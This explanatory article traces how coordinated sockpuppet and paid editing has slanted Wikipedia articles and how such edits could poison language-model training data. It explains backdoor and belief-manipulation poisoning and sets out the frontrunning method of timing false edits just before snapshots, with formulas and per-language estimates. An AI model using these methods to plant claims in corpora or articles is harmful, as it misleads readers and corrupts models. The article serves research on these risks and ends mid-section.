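# Coordinated sockpuppet editing of Wikipedia and the poisoning of language model training data

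## How Wikipedia is edited and how language models learn from it

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, which have long typically included Wikipedia. Someone who adds a false statement to an article might therefore change what a model tells people who have never read that article. Organised groups have added slanted text to Wikipedia for about two decades, often through networks of false accounts. Whether the same methods could teach a model false claims is a newer question, and the answer depends on how Wikipedia is edited and how models learn from it.

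Suppose a dam near the fictional town of Kelverton collapsed in 1974 because its builder used poor concrete. The company that inherited the builder's name wants an earthquake listed as the cause in Wikipedia's article on the dam.

### How an edit goes live

To change an article, someone opens it, presses the edit button, rewrites a sentence, adds a short note describing the change (the edit summary) and publishes. On most articles in the English edition, the new text is public within seconds, without prior approval. Afterwards, volunteers check recent changes and programs undo obvious vandalism.

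Every article has a public revision history. According to Wikipedia's help page on page history, each entry gives the edit's date, time, account name and summary, and readers can compare any two versions to see which words changed. People can also edit without logging in. Until November 2025, the history on English Wikipedia showed these editors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify their internet connections. Logged-out edits now appear under a temporary account name of the form "~2025-01234-78", as Bri, Soni and Oltrepier reported in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (2025). Administrators, who are editors trusted by the community with extra tools, can still see the addresses, as can holders of a special permission, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. The history therefore gives much detail about changes to the text but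 little about the people who made them, because it links each change only to an account, and people who register choose their own account names.

An editor who disagrees with the earthquake sentence can revert it. Wikipedia's help page on reverting counts any edit that returns all or part of a page to an earlier version as a revert, whatever button the editor used. Reverts are usually quick. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that found vandalism lasts a few minutes on average. That average covers only vandalism that somebody noticed, so it leaves out false sentences that nobody recognises as false. The earthquake claim is much closer to that kind of edit than to obvious vandalism such as a page full of swear words.

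Two editors who keep undoing each other's changes are edit warring, and administrators can block both. Wikipedia's edit warring policy includes the three-revert rule, which bars an editor from making more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. The limit covers all of a person's accounts combined, so an editor who wants to exceed it has a reason to open a second account and hide the connection. The policy exempts reverts of edits by banned or blocked users, so once editors have established that a new account belongs to someone who is already blocked, they can undo its edits freely.

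Administrators can protect an article that attracts repeated disruptive edits. Semi-protection prevents logged-out editors and very new accounts from editing it. A stricter level requires an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit. Some language editions, including the German one, also hide newcomers' edits from ordinary readers until an experienced editor has checked them. These measures are good at stopping people who want to make changes quickly, but are less effective against someone willing to maintain an account for months first.

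The sourcing rules matter more to the Kelverton edit. Wikipedia's verifiability policy puts the burden of proof on whoever adds or restores a statement, who must provide an inline citation to a reliable published source that directly supports it. Other editors may remove material that needs a citation and lacks one, and they should immediately remove poorly sourced or unsourced contentious claims about living people. An editor could easily delete an uncited claim about an earthquake, but if the claim cites an out-of-print engineering journal, a sceptical editor has to find the journal and read it to check the claim.

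### Sockpuppets, brigades and undisclosed paid editors

If the footnote doesn't settle the dispute, editors take it to the article's talk page and try to reach consensus. The quality of the arguments is supposed to decide the outcome, but the number of editors on each side also has some influence, which gives people a reason to fake support with sockpuppets.

A sockpuppet is one of several accounts that the same person or organisation runs while posing as independent editors. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy allows second accounts for purposes such as privacy or safe use of a public computer, but forbids using them deceptively to create an illusion of support, evade a block, or split a record of edits to hide the pattern. It also names less obvious variants, such as "strawman" accounts, used to argue the opposing side badly on purpose, and "sleepers", old unused accounts that someone revives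 and presents as different people.

A brigade is a group of real people who coordinate off Wikipedia to push articles in one direction. The policy's nearest term is meatpuppetry, which means recruiting friends, colleagues or like-minded strangers to support one side of a dispute. Brigades are hard to police because their members are separate people. CheckUser, the restricted tool that compares accounts' recent technical data, may show no connection between people using separate computers in separate cities. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors that rules on serious disputes, partly addressed this problem in 2005. It ruled that editors may treat a party as one user with sockpuppets when nobody can tell whether it is that or several users with similar habits.

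Undisclosed paid editing is editing for a client or employer without declaring it, whether through one account or several. Wikipedia's terms of use forbid it.

A Kelverton employee who runs six accounts that agree with each other on the talk page is using sockpuppets. Twenty retired engineers who arrange over a mailing list to defend the company's reputation are a brigade. A freelancer who takes the company's money without disclosing it and edits from one account is an undisclosed paid editor, and one who opens five more accounts for the job is also using sockpuppets. These definitions apply whether the added text is true or false, and a sincere editor who adds a false sentence while working alone meets none of them.

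### What a model learns in training and what it looks up

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text from which a language model first learns. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that text more probable. Over trillions of pieces, the model learns grammar, style and many facts. Training on the article about the Kelverton dam makes the model more likely to complete "the dam collapsed because of" with the cause the article gives. This tendency is spread across numbers that also serve thousands of other purposes, and the model does not keep the documents themselves. Developers then train the model further, on a much smaller set of examples, to answer questions and follow instructions.

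Most of the raw material for pretraining is web text of very mixed quality. Developers extract the text from the pages, filter it, remove duplicates and decide how much weight to give each source. Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of a modern corpus by count (0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open one), but developers value it more than its size suggests. Its articles are long, orderly and cover almost everything, and the licence lets anyone reuse them. Volunteers have also already done much of the cleaning. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told the Associated Press that he was happy for AI models to train on its data "because it's human curated". Some developers save it for the end of pretraining. The French company Pleias used Wikimedia data in its annealing phase, a late stage that calls for the most refined text, according to a statement by its chief executive, Anastasia Stasenko,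 on the site of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service. The statement is a customer's testimonial, so it is decent evidence of how Pleias used the data but poor evidence that the data improved its model.

Wikipedia's quality varies by language. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2026), an audit of its many editions, found text in the wrong language or script, repeated placeholder articles and heavy concentrations of bot-generated articles. Models trained on a filtered version largely matched or beat models trained on the raw text, with the largest gains for the weaker editions. These problems come from neglect rather than deception, but they are a reason to doubt that volunteers have looked closely at everything developers download from Wikipedia.

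Chatbots also use Wikipedia through retrieval, which is separate from training. In retrieval, a chatbot fetches web pages while it answers and draws on their text. PPC Land's *Wikipedia turns 25 with eyes on AI survival and tech partnerships* describes July 2025 research on 10,000 search keywords, which found that Google's AI Mode cited Wikipedia more than any other domain, with about 12% of appearances. The Foundation supplies data suited to either use. Its paid plans include daily snapshots (dated copies of the content) and a live stream of revisions, according to *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*.

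Retrieval and pretraining differ most in what happens after a correction. If a chatbot retrieves the Kelverton article on Monday and an editor restores the mention of concrete on Tuesday, the chatbot can fetch the right answer on Wednesday. If the earthquake sentence was in the pretraining corpus and the model learned it, the revert doesn't change the model, and the error can last until the developer retrains or replaces the model. A chatbot repeating a false sentence from Wikipedia is weak evidence of poisoned training because it may have looked the sentence up, so a fair test requires switching retrieval off.

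### Two forms of data poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in training data to change how a model behaves. Researchers have studied several kinds, and two matter for Wikipedia.

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger phrase appears. For example, a model might answer questions normally but produce gibberish whenever a prompt contains the words "copper lantern seven". Tests that don't include the phrase won't reveal the problem.

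Belief manipulation makes a model assert or prefer a chosen claim without a trigger. In the invented Kelverton example, anyone who asks why the dam failed gets an answer about an earthquake. Researchers can measure the effect without waiting for the model to produce the claim. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text favouring one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

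What sockpuppets and brigades already do is much closer to belief manipulation than to planting a backdoor. Their edits have to be ordinary prose making claims about the world, because other editors read them. A trigger phrase followed by nonsense would stand out in an encyclopedia article. However, a backdoor has no contradicting text to overcome, since legitimate documents don't mention "copper lantern seven", while a false claim about why a dam failed has to compete with every newspaper report and engineering paper that gives the real cause.

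### Four conditions

Coordinated editing of Wikipedia could make a language model assert a false fact from its training, with retrieval switched off, only if four conditions are met. The text must stay on the page long enough for someone to copy it. A copy that developers use must include it. The text must survive curation. And the model must learn the claim and keep it through the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

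Graf and colleagues set out a similar chain for text that outsiders add to web pages, and they put it as a product of probabilities. Adapted to Wikipedia, it reads:

P(reaches the corpus) = P(stays) × P(capture, if it stays) × P(survives curation, if captured)

Their own figures, for comment sections on ordinary websites, show how quickly such a product shrinks. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. When they swapped planted text into saved copies of those pages, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters. The product of these three rates is about 0.13%. On Wikipedia, nearly every article is open to editing, and the hard part is keeping the edit in place.

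The product leaves out learning because a page passes or fails the earlier steps mostly independently of other pages, whereas what a model learns depends on how many documents carrying the claim got through and how many contradict it. Later training can also partly undo what the model learned. In Graf and colleagues' small models, a round of instruction training with no planted text removed most of the planted preference. Success at one step is therefore not evidence of success at the next, so judging the risk requires examining each of the four.

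Edits meant to mislead human readers can look the same as edits meant to influence a language model, but the two aims have different requirements. Somebody writing for human readers wants attention, ideally on a prominent article when people are looking it up. A false sentence about an earthquake that stays up for six hours on the anniversary of the disaster might mislead thousands of people without appearing in any copy of Wikipedia. Somebody writing for a training corpus doesn't need readers and would prefer that nobody look. Graf and colleagues describe the audience in this case as crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and then the models, so both the choice of site and the wording may differ from those of ordinary propaganda. A campaign to persuade people can still end up in a corpus by accident if its text lasts. But evidence that a group distorted an article for its readers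 doesn't show whether the group had models in mind, or whether any model learned the distortion.

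## How sockpuppet networks and brigades have changed articles

Text added to Wikipedia can reach a training corpus only if it stays on the page long enough for someone to copy it. Volunteers have undone some suspicious edits the same day and missed others for ten years. The number of accounts involved does not reliably predict how long an edit will last. Nine accounts that targeted US election candidates in 2026 kept one rewrite up for two and a half weeks, while an editor with a handful of accounts kept invented Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia for a decade.

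### How long hoaxes survive

The most thorough measurements come from Kumar, West and Leskovec's *Disinformation on the Web* (2016). They collected the 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that had passed through an initial volunteer check, called patrol, and that editors had later flagged as hoaxes and deleted. A hoax in this study is a whole article about something that doesn't exist, such as "Balboa Creole French", a fictional language of a real Californian island.

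Trusted editors checked 80% of new articles within an hour of their creation and 95% within a day. Editors flagged 90% of hoaxes within an hour of that check, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. About 1% of hoaxes, or roughly 200 articles, lasted more than a year.

A hoax's odds of survival rise after the first day. Of the hoaxes that survived it, 90% also survived the next day, half lasted at least another month and 18% lasted at least another year. This could be because the remaining hoaxes were better made, or because few people look closely at an article once patrol is over. Survival times alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

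Kumar and colleagues studied 301 hoaxes that had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day, comparing them with hoaxes that patrollers had caught and with genuine articles created on the same days. The surviving hoaxes were longer than the genuine articles, with a median of 134 words against 71. They also had nearly as many links to other Wikipedia articles, with a median of 11 against 12, while the median for the hoaxes that patrollers had caught was zero.

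Other Wikipedia articles usually mention a real subject long before it gets its own article. Among surviving hoaxes with an earlier mention, 24% were first mentioned less than an hour before the hoax article appeared, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. Logged-out editors added 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, compared with 19% for genuine subjects. The researchers suspected that many of these editors were the hoaxers themselves. They also suspected that sockpuppets had added some of the other mentions, but could not check this.

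Accounts less than an hour old created 60% of the failed hoaxes, 25% of the successful ones and about 3% of the genuine articles.

Readers are a weak safeguard against hoaxes. Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax beside a genuine article of similar appearance and told them not to search the web. People picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to suspect short articles with few links. A program that used appearance, the creator's editing history and the article's connections to other articles scored 86% on the same pairs. When it used appearance alone, it did no better than chance. Kumar and colleagues also ran the program over Wikipedia's whole history and found an article about "Steve Moertel", a supposed popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had been up for six years and 11 months.

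The dataset behind these figures contains only hoaxes that somebody caught, so it leaves out any that are still undetected. It also leaves out false statements inside genuine articles, because Wikipedia has no tag for a single false fact in an otherwise correct page. The Kelverton company's sentence about an earthquake would be one such statement. Most of the evidence about changes inside existing articles comes from individual cases.

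### One person posing as several

Zhemao, the editor behind the invented Russian history, wrote more than 200 articles on Chinese Wikipedia between about 2012 and 2022. The articles described the wars, nobles and economy of medieval Russia in great detail, including a huge silver mine at Kashin, and much of the detail was fiction. Zhemao posed as a scholar of Russian history and used at least four accounts, some of them to pretend to be other editors who supported the work. The articles cited Russian books, which few volunteers on Chinese Wikipedia could read.

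A Chinese novelist known as Yifan read about the silver mine in 2022, tried to learn more and found that the references didn't support the article. Zhemao apologised and admitted inventing material to fill gaps in machine-translated sources. Administrators blocked the accounts, and editors deleted most of the articles. Zhemao had also edited articles that other people had started. Volunteers couldn't delete those entirely, so they had to separate the real history from the invented parts.

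The accounts in a much larger network mostly avoided arguments and divided up the work. In *The article in the most languages*, Grnrchst (2025) traced as many as 200 accounts, plus many more proxy IP addresses (which hide an editor's location), that had promoted the American artist David Woodard for over a decade. By 2025, Woodard had articles in 335 language editions, more than any other subject. Grnrchst checked all of them and found only six that had been started by editors unconnected to the network.

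The account Swmmng wrote articles about Woodard and useful ones about Czech artists. BarunH uploaded photographs of Woodard, and Judgtastic inserted his name into articles on other subjects. Logged-out editors, apparently from several countries, then spread the photographs and trivia. In March 2014, for example, an editor with a French IP address added a photograph to the English article two hours after BarunH uploaded it. To anyone watching that article, the edit would have looked like the work of a passing volunteer.

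The network then moved into editions with few active volunteers. Between August 2017 and March 2019, Swmmng created articles about Woodard in at least 92 languages, about one every six days. Most were very short and probably machine-translated. In March 2019 another editor left Swmmng a message asking about them, and the new articles almost stopped.

The campaign resumed on a large scale in 2021, this time more carefully. From December 2021 until June 2025, 183 accounts each created one Woodard article in a different language edition. Each account made dozens of minor edits to unrelated pages, added its article, made a few more edits and then stopped editing. A volunteer on any one edition would have seen a single newcomer with a harmless record, and only someone comparing editions could have noticed the repetition. Some volunteers welcomed the newcomer. One on the edition in Tumbuka, a language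 of southern Africa, described feeling "hope and joy" that the small community had gained another native editor.

Volunteers on the Italian edition deleted its article and kept it deleted when another account tried to bring it back. A Polish editor moved a garbled translation out of the encyclopedia, but a different account recreated the article less than a week later. Most of the network's work survived until Grnrchst looked at all the editions together in 2025. Stewards, volunteers with powers across every edition, then deleted 235 articles, and editors on individual editions dealt with most of the others through discussions. A month after Grnrchst published the full findings, 20 articles remained.

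The smaller insertions were harder to clean up. On English Wikipedia alone, Woodard's name had appeared in at least 93 other articles, including those on pliers, the brown pelican and a German motorway. Grnrchst couldn't follow every lead and saw signs of further accounts. Much of this material was trivia rather than falsehood, but some of it misled by omission. A San Francisco newspaper's story about Woodard's trip to a Paraguayan colony founded by German white supremacists had "Pure Aryan" in its title. Somebody removed those words from the citation in the English article, and every translation left them out too.

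Grnrchst concluded that Woodard or someone close to him ran the network. Wikipedia's own investigation later confirmed that the accounts were linked, but not who ran them. The Signpost wrote in 2020, about a different public relations case, that an investigation confined to Wikipedia can never completely prove who is behind an account, partly because editors can impersonate other people.

### Deleting criticism for clients

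Coordinated editors can also change an article by removing material. In January 2026 Claire Wilmot of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, linked a network of 26 sockpuppets to Web3 Consulting. According to Wilmot, the London public relations firm Portland Communications had used this contractor to edit Wikipedia for clients. The network was active for almost a decade, and administrators blocked some of its accounts in 2020 and the rest in 2024 on suspicion of undisclosed paid editing.

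The accounts buried references to critical reporting about Qatar before the 2022 World Cup and obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. They also promoted one side of Libya's government after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, according to Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry*. Burying a reference is less conspicuous than deleting it because the reference can stay in the article, but further down or among so much favourable material that few readers will reach it.

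Wilmot considered the changes to the article on AGRA among the most egregious. AGRA, formerly the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, promotes commercial seeds and fertiliser with money from the Gates Foundation. According to U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, in 2020 and 2021 the accounts removed the section on evaluations and critiques, deleted references to research showing that AGRA had missed its own goals, and replaced critical material with promotional language or AGRA's own publications.

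One of the deleted references was a 2020 paper by Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University. AGRA had aimed to reduce hunger and to double the productivity and incomes of 30 million small farmers. Wise analysed national agricultural data from the countries in its programmes and reported that it had missed these goals, and that the number of hungry people there had risen by about 30%. The accounts also altered the dates and details of AGRA's targets. Changing a deadline can make a missed goal look like one still in progress to readers who don't know the original date.

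Editors restored the deleted research after Wilmot published her findings. By then it had been missing for at least four years, including more than a year after administrators blocked the last of the accounts. A block stops an account from making new edits but leaves its old ones in place until somebody reviews them.

By contrast, when an editor whom Wilmot did not connect to the network deleted a long section of critiques from the same article in July 2021, other editors restored it the same day. The size of the deletion can't fully explain the difference, because the network had removed a whole section too, but it may have played a part. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) quotes one of the group's own staff, Alberto Fittarelli, who argues that small edits lend credibility to a narrative "precisely because they are hardly noticeable".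 The network's replacement text may also have helped, or the right person may not have been watching that day.

Portland has denied the allegations, the Guardian reported. AGRA confirmed that it had hired Portland but said it had no knowledge of Web3 Consulting, and the Gates Foundation told Wise that it had no part in any effort to edit pages about AGRA. U.S. Right to Know, which Wise has written for, is an advocacy group critical of the Gates Foundation's agricultural programmes, so it is not a neutral judge of how serious the edits were. Anyone can check the edits in the article's history, but the claims about who ordered and paid for them depend on Wilmot's reporting.

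Such arrangements were not new. In a 2013 letter, the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyers accused Wiki-PR, a Texas company, of using sockpuppets or recruited supporters to make articles it had written for money look like the work of unbiased editors, according to The Independent's *Wikipedia names Texas PR firm over false manipulation of site entries*. Wilmot thinks the 26 accounts are probably a small part of what powerful institutions do to clean up their reputations.

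### Rewriting candidates before an election

*Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes accounts that had until the US midterm elections in November to make their edits, whereas a reputation firm can wait years for the right moment.

On September 21, 2026, an account named 4hgoat rewrote the political positions section of the article on Amish Shah, the Democratic nominee in Arizona's 1st congressional district. The account deleted a passage that called Shah a "moderate Democrat" with a reputation for working across party lines. In its place, the account wrote that Shah had taken part in a 2019 health care panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America and had previously supported Medicare for All, a proposal for a single public health insurance programme. A week later, the account added that Shah's opponents had described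 him as a socialist.

Shah's Republican opponent had indeed described him that way in a speech on September 10, and the party's congressional campaign committee had circulated video of the 2019 event. The edit added facts that fitted the Republican message and removed a description that didn't. An editor who checked only whether each new statement was true could have left most of it in place.

The rewrite remained in some form until October 8, when an administrator restored the earlier wording. People viewed the article about 10,800 times in those two and a half weeks. Administrators have since blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts, after finding that some shared devices and locations and others had tried to restore text soon after a block. Nine of the accounts had made 163 edits to pages about competitive races in the ten weeks before the election, mostly about candidates in five Republican-held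 districts that Democrats hoped to win.

The 4hgoat accounts lasted weeks and the Portland contractor's network lasted years. Both slanted articles about real people and organisations, so timing and attention probably explain more of the difference than the kind of edit does. A candidate's article attracts supporters, opponents and journalists during a campaign. The 4hgoat accounts also had no time to wait after a setback, and they restored the same text minutes or hours after a block, which gave administrators a way to connect them. If the aim was to influence voters, two and a half weeks of editing in early autumn may still have been worth the effort.

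### Taking over the administrators' tools

Unlike all of these networks, which had to get past administrators, the people slanting articles on Croatian Wikipedia were its administrators. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024) interviewed 15 people about how a small group controlled the edition from at least 2011 to 2020, and why this did not happen on the Serbian edition.

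The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia began with the appointment of administrators. The founding editors became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. One of the founders of Serbian Wikipedia recalled that a member of this new generation was for a time practically the only active bureaucrat (a user who can grant or remove administrator status). Promotion came to depend on personal connections.

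The group coordinated privately on Discord and Telegram and presented its decisions on Wikipedia as if they were a consensus. It also used sockpuppets to rig votes for new administrators. A steward told the researchers that one leading administrator had installed friendly colleagues, including two with access to CheckUser, a tool that could have exposed the group's sockpuppets. The steward said one of the two later fabricated CheckUser data to help that administrator during abuse investigations.

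Once in charge, its members had less need to fake support, because they could remove their opponents. The edition had no formal policy on when administrators could block people. One interviewee remembered an administrator blocking an editor for "hate speech" after the editor pointed out the edition's far-right bias. Another described administrators monitoring contributions on LGBT subjects and repeatedly deleting them over linguistic or stylistic technicalities.

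One affected article was the Croatian Wikipedia's entry on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration camp run by the Ustaše. The Ustaše were the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state and killed hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. Between 2017 and 2020, the article falsely called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave the much lower death tolls offered by known Holocaust deniers the same weight as historians' estimates, making a fringe position look like one side of a scholarly debate.

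Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* reports that a Wikimedia Foundation assessment of Croatian Wikipedia found "profound distortion of content in hundreds of articles", some of which had been online for more than a decade. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* gives examples from the assessment. Editors cited far-right news sites to disparage left-wing and liberal politicians, and coined the word "yugocommunism" for an alleged communist conspiracy against the Croatian nation.

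Publicity alone did not stop the group. The news site Balkan Insight reported in 2018 that the edition played down Ustaše crimes, but the description of Jasenovac lasted another two years. By 2020 volunteers had removed many of the administrators and banned the worst offenders, but much of the text still needed fixing. The Signpost reported in 2021 that, according to the Foundation's assessment, the recovery was incomplete and banned administrators might return with new accounts. Administrators whom Kharazian and colleagues interviewed in 2022 said the damage was still holding the edition back.

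Serbian Wikipedia was also an attractive target for nationalists, but it had granted administrative powers much more freely from the start. Its founder recalled giving administrator rights to anyone who stayed for a month and bureaucrat rights after two. Granting rights this freely kept any single faction from controlling appointments. The edition also wrote rules for removing administrators and required voters to have accounts at least three months old with recent edits, which made it harder to pack a vote with sockpuppets.

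The comparison explains persuasively how the capture happened, but it draws on only one captured edition and 15 interviews, so it can't show how common such captures are. Kharazian and colleagues do point to Azerbaijani Wikipedia, where editors complained of sockpuppets, private decision-making and revisionist articles on the Armenian genocide. That dispute ended in 2019 when one administrator was removed, but a steward acknowledged that the underlying problems remained.

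### A brigade that may not have been one

Wikipedia editors who share a cause can support each other without coordinating, which is often hard to distinguish from a brigade. English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee faced this problem in its fifth case on Israel and Palestine, which it closed in January 2025.

Critics of Wikipedia's coverage accused a group of pro-Palestinian editors of coordinating to turn articles against Israel. In a report that March, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, argued that at least 30 editors had worked together. The Wikimedia Foundation rejected the report's conclusions. Editors accused of this said they kept meeting on the same articles because they shared an interest in the subject. They also complained that banned pro-Israel users kept returning with new sockpuppets.

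The committee barred editors on both sides from the topic. It also created a sanction under which no more than a third of an editor's edits can be about the conflict. The committee rules on editors' conduct and does not decide what articles should say, so anyone who thought the articles were slanted before the ruling, in either direction, still had to argue for changes one article at a time.

People who follow the same war closely often revert the same edits and vote the same way, so overlapping activity is weak evidence of a brigade without other evidence, such as messages asking people to turn up. Wikipedia's co-founder, Larry Sanger, made such an appeal publicly in 2026, when he tried to recruit followers to help change the site's rules on representing different viewpoints (Gustafson, 2026, *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*). The attempt failed and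 Wikipedia barred him. Gustafson, a longtime editor, argues that the proposal was allowed but the way Sanger pursued it broke the rules.

### Falsehood, slant and omission

An outright falsehood is an untrue statement, such as a description of a silver mine that never existed. A slanted passage may contain only true statements, chosen or worded to mislead. An omission removes true information. The comparison below covers the cases with reasonably clear dates.

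| Case | Accounts | How long changes lasted | Main kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhemao | At least 4 | Up to about 10 years | Falsehood |
| Woodard | Up to 200 | Almost 9 years for the network's earliest articles | Promotion, some omission |
| Portland's alleged contractor | 26 | At least 4 years on AGRA's article | Omission and slant |
| Croatian Wikipedia | A small group of administrators | More than 10 years | Slant, some falsehood |
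| 4hgoat | 13 blocked, 9 of which edited election pages | Two and a half weeks for one rewrite | Slant and omission |

Slant and omission are more common than invention in the long-lived cases. One good source can refute a false sentence, and the verifiability policy lets any editor remove a claim that lacks support. An omission leaves no sentence to refute, so an editor will notice that Wise's paper is missing only if they already know it exists or read old versions of the article. An editor who objects to slant has to argue about balance, and those arguments can go on for years.

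These five cases are a small and skewed sample, though. Journalists and researchers wrote about them because they were striking, and nobody can count the false statements that remain undetected. A dull false claim citing a hard-to-obtain source might last as long as any omission.

How long a false claim survives depends on how much attention the page gets, as well as on the kind of edit. Gustafson says that Wikipedia's most popular articles on politics and philosophy are thorough, while less prominent ones don't consistently get much scrutiny. The hoax study supports this only weakly. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation was just −0.23, and 24 hoaxes each got more than 10,000 views before anyone caught them. A well-made false claim can therefore last even on a page that many people read.

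These kinds of change affect a language model differently. Deleting Wise's paper from one article gives a model no false claim to learn, and the model can still encounter the paper elsewhere in its training data. A slanted article is closer to the text that Graf and colleagues planted to make a model favour one company over another. Only an outright falsehood could teach a model a specific false fact. Training data would have contained far less text contradicting Zhemao's silver mine than contradicting a false cause for the Kelverton collapse, because historians don't write papers disputing the existence of a mine they have never heard of.

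## How an edit enters a Wikipedia snapshot: good timing or long survival

Developers who train a model on Wikipedia usually download a snapshot instead of crawling the live site, which Wikipedia forbids. The false sentence about an earthquake at Kelverton gets into the snapshot if it is on the page when Wikimedia's servers copy the article, even if an editor removes it a minute later. An edit can therefore get in by being live briefly at the right time, or by staying up so long that the timing hardly matters.

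Reverting an edit does not change snapshots that already contain it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a training corpus of openly licensed text, used Wikimedia's files from March 2025 and kept only the latest version of each page. If the earthquake sentence was in the article when the servers copied it that March, removing it in April would not have changed the corpus.

Researchers may also use a snapshot years after its publication. *When to Review* (2026), a study of how to teach models new facts without making them forget old ones, used English Wikipedia snapshots from November 2023 and January 2024 in some of its experiments. Another of its corpora consisted of text that editors had added or changed between two snapshots. A recent false edit would make up a larger share of such a corpus than of a whole snapshot.

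### Frontrunning

Carlini and colleagues introduced the idea of relying on timing in a paper released in 2023 and published at a conference in 2024. They called it frontrunning, which means making an edit just before a snapshot so that the snapshot includes it even if it is soon reverted. Someone who knows roughly when the servers will copy an article needs the edit to last only until then, whereas an edit made at a random time may be reverted before the next snapshot.

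Suppose the servers copy the Kelverton article at 2:40 pm. If an employee adds the earthquake sentence at 2:45, the snapshot won't include it. Nor will it if the employee adds the sentence at noon and a volunteer reverts it at 12:05. But if the employee adds it at 2:20 and a volunteer reverts it at 3:00, the snapshot will include it permanently, even though it was in the live article for only 40 minutes.

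Carlini and colleagues built their estimate from these two ways of failing. In simplified form, it is:

Share captured = average over all articles of [edit made in time] × [1 − P(reverted before copying)]

The first bracket is 1 if the edit comes before the copying and 0 if it comes after, so an article scores 0 if the edit is late. If the edit is in time but there is a 40% chance that someone will revert it before the servers copy the page, the article scores 0.6. An earlier edit is less likely to be late but gives volunteers longer to revert it, so the attacker has to balance the two risks.

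To measure how quickly volunteers undo edits, the researchers collected all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reverts by phrases that editors often use in edit summaries and assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it. About half of the reverts came within five minutes and 90% within a day, but roughly 32% took more than an hour.

Like the average for vandalism, these times leave out false sentences that nobody noticed. The method also understates some of the times. If vandalism had been on a page for a week and someone fixed a comma just before a volunteer removed the vandalism, the method would have measured only the time since that edit.

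The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. This is much lower than 32% partly because they were cautious. They knew only a range of times within which the servers had copied each article, so they counted an edit only if it was made by the earliest time in that range and survived until the latest. They were generous to the attacker in choosing the best timing with hindsight, but they didn't consider this a major limitation, since an attacker could learn from earlier snapshots.

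The 6.5% figure is more useful as the odds that one edit enters a snapshot, about 1 in 15, than as a forecast of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could corrupt. To reach 6.5% across the encyclopedia, an attacker would have to edit millions of articles in about a day. Carlini and colleagues left out account rate limits and IP bans, and acknowledged that these would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. Someone editing only the Kelverton article wouldn't run into those limits. The estimate also assumes just one attempt per article. Repeated attempts would improve the odds, but would draw attention to the page and could break the three-revert rule.

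The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia because they thought planting false text to time its removal would be unethical. They calculated their result from past edits, so they did not test whether volunteers would treat a planted sentence like the edits in their data. A well-written claim with a citation might last longer than typical vandalism, and a burst of similar edits just before a snapshot might attract unusual attention.

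### Other languages

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than the English one.

Carlini and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing rather than to small editions having fewer volunteers to revert edits. Smaller editions take less time to copy, and the copying is more regular, so an attacker can time an edit more precisely.

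The lowest estimates don't necessarily mean that an edition is safe. For editions with few edits, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, the researchers had less information about when the servers had copied each page, so their cautious method produced very low estimates. They also couldn't obtain the snapshots they needed for the German, Czech and Chinese editions, so the results don't cover Chinese Wikipedia, where Zhemao's invented Russian history lasted for a decade.

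These differences matter because multilingual training sets often rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

### Fewer snapshots since January 2026

During the study, Wikimedia archived English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it before the paper came out.

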